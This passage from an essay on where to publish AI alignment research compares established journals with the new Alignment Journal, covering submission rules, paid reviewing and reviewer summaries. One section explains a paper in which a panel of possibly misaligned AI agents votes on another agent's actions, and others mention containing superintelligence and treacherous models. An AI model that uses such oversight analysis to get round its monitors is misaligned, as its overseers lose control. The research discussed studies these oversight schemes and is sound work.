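Riedel and Deibel inadvertently support this view. They used the motivation test partly because there are "far too many papers that are merely relevant to safety" to list them all. Their example is research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. They also noticed that borderline papers, such as those on self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate citation rankings. The test may therefore exclude more papers than it admits.

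The wide sense of safety research gives the journals more safety papers, but not necessarily a larger share of the total, because it also adds all the work on safe learning and robustness that researchers post as preprints or present at conferences, including nearly everything on constrained training for language models. The better argument for calling the journals central is that people still use a few of their papers as starting points many years later. That gives alignment researchers a good reason to read these journals, but not much reason to submit to them.

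## What the journals offer long and theoretical papers, and the new Alignment Journal

Researchers with long or theoretical papers have more reason than most to submit to AIJ, JAIR or JMLR, because conferences usually limit the main text to eight to ten pages and give reviewers only a few weeks to check proofs. In 2026, MacKinlay and Riedel announced an alternative, the Alignment Journal, which is for foundational work. In late October it had four papers under review and had published none.

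### What the three journals accept

Length is not much of an obstacle. JMLR has published both the six-page description of OmniSafe and Geiger's 64-page article. Experiments are not always necessary either. Cohen's paper has one toy experiment and Geiger's has none on trained networks, so a JMLR paper can rest almost entirely on proofs. AIJ published *Reward is enough*, which has neither theorems nor experiments. An argument without mathematics would probably have to go to AIJ as a position paper or to JAIR's AI and Society track.

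Surveys are currently the hardest papers to place. JMLR takes them only by invitation and JAIR has paused them until at least January, which leaves AIJ. García and Fernández would now need an invitation to submit their survey to JMLR.

A journal's decision also matters more for surveys than it used to. Since 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, the main preprint server, has required survey and position papers to pass peer review before it posts them. Researchers can still post these papers on a personal website or the Alignment Forum, but fewer computer scientists will look there. A moderator could easily mistake a conceptual paper about the goals of future AI systems for a position paper. In October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month. Neither change gives researchers much more reason to send a new theorem to a journal, since the first doesn't cover such papers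 and the second hardly affects anyone who spends a year on a proof.

### Between conferences and journals

JMLR will consider a paper that has already appeared at a conference or workshop if the new version goes into much greater depth and substantively extends the results. Authors must attach the earlier paper and explain the differences, and the reviewers judge whether these are large enough. New theorems, an entirely new application or a significant new analysis may be enough, but adding proofs that the conference paper left out, extra references or small variations on the old experiments is not.

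This rule is a problem for theorists. Suppose a conference paper states a guarantee for a learner with finitely many models and omits the proof for lack of space. Adding the proof wouldn't make the paper eligible for the journal, even though reviewers' time to check full proofs is one of the best reasons to use a journal. The authors would also have to prove something new, perhaps that the guarantee holds for infinitely many models. It might be better to send the full version to the journal first, unless they need the conference paper for their careers. JMLR also considers papers that are still under review at a conference, provided that the conference explicitly allows it and the two versions differ as much as the rule requires.

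Authors can also present an already published journal article at a conference. AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, has a journal track for this. Its March 2024 proceedings, for example, contain a one-page reprint of the abstract of *Discovering Agents* by Kenton and colleagues. The full article stays in AIJ, so the authors reach a conference audience without cutting the paper to conference length or publishing it twice.

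The track does not get research to readers sooner, since the preprint of *Discovering Agents* was 19 months old by then. It may not help a researcher's career much either, because a hiring committee could reasonably decline to count a reprinted abstract as a conference paper.

### The founders' complaints

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of the Alignment Journal, see problems with every existing kind of venue. They think traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and often lack expertise in the problems that motivate alignment research. Machine learning conferences are faster, but they favour short-term gains in capability over understanding, and their reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't offer formal publication. Online forums are very fast, but only the most popular posts get expert scrutiny.

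The founders' complaint about expense doesn't apply to JAIR or JMLR. Their complaint about slowness is fairer, since acceptance at JAIR takes more than nine months on average and they hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission. Their complaint about editors' unfamiliarity with the field is the most serious, because working faster wouldn't fix it.

The Alignment Journal's founders chose a journal over a conference partly so that papers could appear all year round. They also want many reviewers from neighbouring fields, whereas conferences tend to draw reviewers from the people who submitted papers. They would rather pay reviewers to work quickly than set deadlines, which they think can make reviews sloppy.

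### What the editors want

The Alignment Journal is for work on the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems, with aligned superintelligence as the ultimate purpose. A paper's main claim has to remain important after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The claim can be a theorem, a formal framework, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. The editors also want more negative results, including impossibility theorems, refutations of published work, and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the authors can explain the failure.

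A good example is *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, one of the four papers the Alignment Journal listed as under review in October. It is about an AI agent that runs too long for a person to approve each of its actions. A panel of other AI agents votes on its proposals instead, and each member approves any proposal that serves its own goals at least as well as a baseline plan does.

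Suppose the person cares equally about time and money, and the panel has one member who cares only about time and another who cares only about money. Neither can be trusted alone, since the first would approve a plan that saves a minute but wastes a lot of money. But if both approve a plan, it must be at least as good as the baseline on time and on money, so the person is no worse off. This panel would be unsafe if a plan could pass despite one objection. With two members of each kind, the same rule is safe, because any three approvals include at least one from each kind.

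The paper proves the general result that a panel can tolerate k objections exactly when, after any k members are removed, the person's utility equals a weighted sum of the remaining members' utilities, with no negative weights, plus a term that is never negative for any available proposal. The paper also reports experiments with existing models, but the theorem does not depend on them.

Editors judge submissions on correctness, insight and value. Correctness covers caveats as well as proofs, and a serious caveat may have to go in the abstract. A good synthesis can offer insight without being strictly new. On value, the paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read *now*.

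The editors reject several common kinds of paper without review:

- interpretability results that report what researchers found in a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of what models can do or tend to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance
- benchmarks and datasets
- training techniques judged mainly by performance
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
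- essays that set out an agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

This list would exclude a large part of current alignment research, because much of it tests particular models. The scope does include "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", but such a study would presumably need a theoretical or conceptual point to avoid rejection.

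The Alignment Journal is an archival venue, so authors can't publish the same work in another journal or at a conference. The editors adopted JMLR's rule on extended conference papers almost word for word, including the part about omitted proofs, so a theorist who has already published a short version gets no better terms than at JMLR. They also require every submission to be on arXiv or one of four similar servers. They make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow, such as some surveys and position papers that arXiv won't post before peer review.

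### Paying reviewers

Reviewers for academic journals usually work for nothing. The Alignment Journal's founders proposed a base payment of $100 plus $20 for each page outside the appendices, and twice as much for an excellent review. They would add $100 for each week that the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper within three weeks would earn

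100 + 20 × 20 + 100 = $600

and an excellent one within two weeks, with the summary, would earn

2 × (100 + 20 × 20) + 200 + 300 = $1,500.

They called these rates a starting point that they might change or abandon. When submissions opened, reviewers were to be paid, with a bonus for finishing early.

Long papers are expensive under this scheme. A standard review of an article as long as Geiger's could cost $1,380 before any bonus, so two reviews would nearly use up the $3,000 per paper that the founders consider a reasonable average. The founders admit that editors on a budget would have a reason to prefer short papers, but think this can be appropriate because long papers take more of a reviewer's time. They do, and unpaid reviewers also spend that extra time, though nobody counts it. But the incentive is awkward for a journal meant to publish careful theoretical work, which often needs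 the extra pages.

The founders had already tried paying reviewers at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, where they offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. This came to about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond in the discussions after the conference. The founders couldn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the conference deadline, so the trial doesn't show that payment works.

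### Summaries by reviewers

Each paper the Alignment Journal accepts comes with a summary by one of its reviewers, which the journal's founders originally called a reviewer abstract. The summary should help people decide whether to read the paper by explaining its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Authors can ask for changes, and if they can't agree with the reviewers and editors, they can withdraw the paper.

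At ODYSSEY, Daniel Herrmann wrote one for a paper by Abram Demski on when an agent using a decision theory would choose to keep it. Herrmann is more candid than authors usually are about their own work. He notes that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic", but he recommends the paper to people interested in how to evaluate decision theories.

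A similar summary might have helped JAIR's paper on containing superintelligence. In two sentences, it could have explained that the theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs but doesn't rule out a safe superintelligence. Journalists might still have ignored the summary, but it would have been on the same page as the abstract.

### Finding people who can judge the work

The shortage of suitable reviewers is probably the main obstacle to publishing alignment theory, and the new journal's boards are its best means of overcoming it. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the eight senior editors, and Paul Christiano, one of the seven advisers, took part in the Forum debate about Cohen's imitator. An editor who knew that debate could ask a reviewer to examine whether the result helps against treacherous models.

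The Alignment Journal also lists papers under review so that researchers can volunteer to review them. A drawback is that if a paper disappears from the list without being published, people can infer that its authors withdrew it or the editors rejected it. In late October, the four listed papers had nine reviewer places in total, of which three were filled. Submissions had only just opened to everyone, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on October 22 in the blog post *The Alignment Journal: Our Approach and Related Projects*, so it is too early to count the unfilled places against the system.

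The managing editors also want language models to suggest reviewers, which is a good use of the models because an editor can easily dismiss a bad suggestion. Authors and reviewers may use AI as well. The Alignment Journal's post on its plans for AI describes a trial at the 2026 AAAI conference, where each of 22,977 submissions received an AI review for less than $1. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and finding technical errors was among the AI reviews' largest advantages. They were weak at judging a paper's novelty and significance. If that weakness persists, AI will help most with checking proofs, and alignment theorists will still need people to judge whether a theorem matters.

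### Which of the seven cases would get in

The editors haven't judged any of the papers from the established journals, but their criteria suggest how they might.

| Case | Likely decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting surveys | Reject | They measure opinion at a particular time, without a theory of AI |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Uncertain | Chow's theorem is general, but its value to alignment researchers is less direct |
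| Imitation learning | Accept | It proves a safety guarantee for a general kind of imitator |
| Containing superintelligence | Accept after major changes | Impossibility theorems are welcome, but the conclusion goes beyond the proof |
| Causal definitions of agents | Accept | They give a formal account of a central concept |
| Reward specification | Mostly uncertain | The papers range from a broad hypothesis to small simulations |
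| Theory of interpretability | Accept | It defines what a finding about a network would have to establish |

The containment paper would test the rule about caveats. A strict editor would ask for changes to its title and its version of Rice's theorem. An even stricter one might decide that a short reduction to the halting problem offers too little insight. Fox's correction and CSER's response would also have had an obvious venue, since the editors invite refutations.

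*Reward is enough* would have trouble being accepted if the editors agreed with its critics that the hypothesis is too vague to be proved wrong. Knox's eight checks apply to any reward function for driving, but most of the paper's evidence concerns ten particular ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues' method for limiting side effects has a formal guarantee about slack, though the editors might consider the experiments too limited to add much.

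The Alignment Journal's scope is narrow. It is currently unlikely to review work on the societal impacts or governance of AI, so Grace and colleagues would still need to submit their forecasting surveys to JAIR, even though few papers from the three journals have had more influence on the public debate about AI risk.

All the likely acceptances appeared in an established journal, so they aren't evidence of a gap. Papers that the established journals rejected, or that authors never submitted to them, would be better evidence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, one of the four papers under review, could plausibly have appeared in AIJ, which published *Discovering Agents*. *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review* would be harder to place. It examines the limitations of more than twenty proposals for controlling a superintelligence, including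 constrained reinforcement learning, pure imitation and pessimism, and two of the three journals are currently closed to uninvited surveys. If most accepted papers resemble the first, the new journal may mainly offer faster and better-informed reviews of work that established journals could already have published.

### Doubts about the new journal

The new journal's most immediate difficulty is its lack of prestige. A paper published in one archival journal cannot then be published in another, so authors may reasonably hesitate to choose an unknown one. The founders plan to give articles permanent identifiers and meet other standard academic requirements, but building a reputation takes longer. They hope that awards for outstanding papers will attract the best work while the bar for acceptance stays modest. They recognise that editors would then confer most of the prestige through a process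 less open to appeal than review.

The boards give the journal some prestige in the meantime. One adviser, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal in 2026, and another, Scott Aaronson, is a well-known theorist of quantum computing. But advisers don't normally handle papers, and the journal still needs to publish good articles.

The Alignment Journal's "gap strategy" could make the problem worse. In their first announcement, the founders gave priority to work that deserves more scrutiny than a blog post gets but is a poor fit for machine learning conferences. This is a sensible way to find neglected papers, but if authors send their strongest work to NeurIPS and only the rest to the new journal, outsiders may see it as a place for rejected papers. In 2021, people raised nearly the same worry about a separate safety journal.

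The Alignment Journal could also isolate alignment researchers from the rest of AI. Its editors are trying to avoid this by inviting work that connects alignment to subjects such as causal inference, economic mechanism design and statistical physics. The senior board includes Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist, and Benjamin Van Roy, a reinforcement learning researcher at Stanford and Google DeepMind. Still, a robotics engineer is much more likely to find Chow's algorithm in JMLR than in an alignment journal, so authors whose results are useful outside alignment have a good reason to keep submitting to the older journals.

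Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Marcus Hutter, an adviser, co-wrote the imitation paper, and several board members work for AI companies whose researchers are likely to submit. Paying reviewers adds another, because editors could favour their friends when choosing reviewers or deciding which reviews are excellent. The founders also worry that outsiders will see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some potential reviewers, including many government employees, can't accept payment, so the founders intend to let reviewers direct the money to a charity.

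The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund provides the Alignment Journal's first-year funding, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind help from NTT Research. The journal is legally part of Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that also runs a research fellowship, and expects to become independent later. Advisers who agree to act as ombudsmen can hear complaints against the editors. This protects authors from an unfair editor, but the ombudsmen come from the same small community as the editors.
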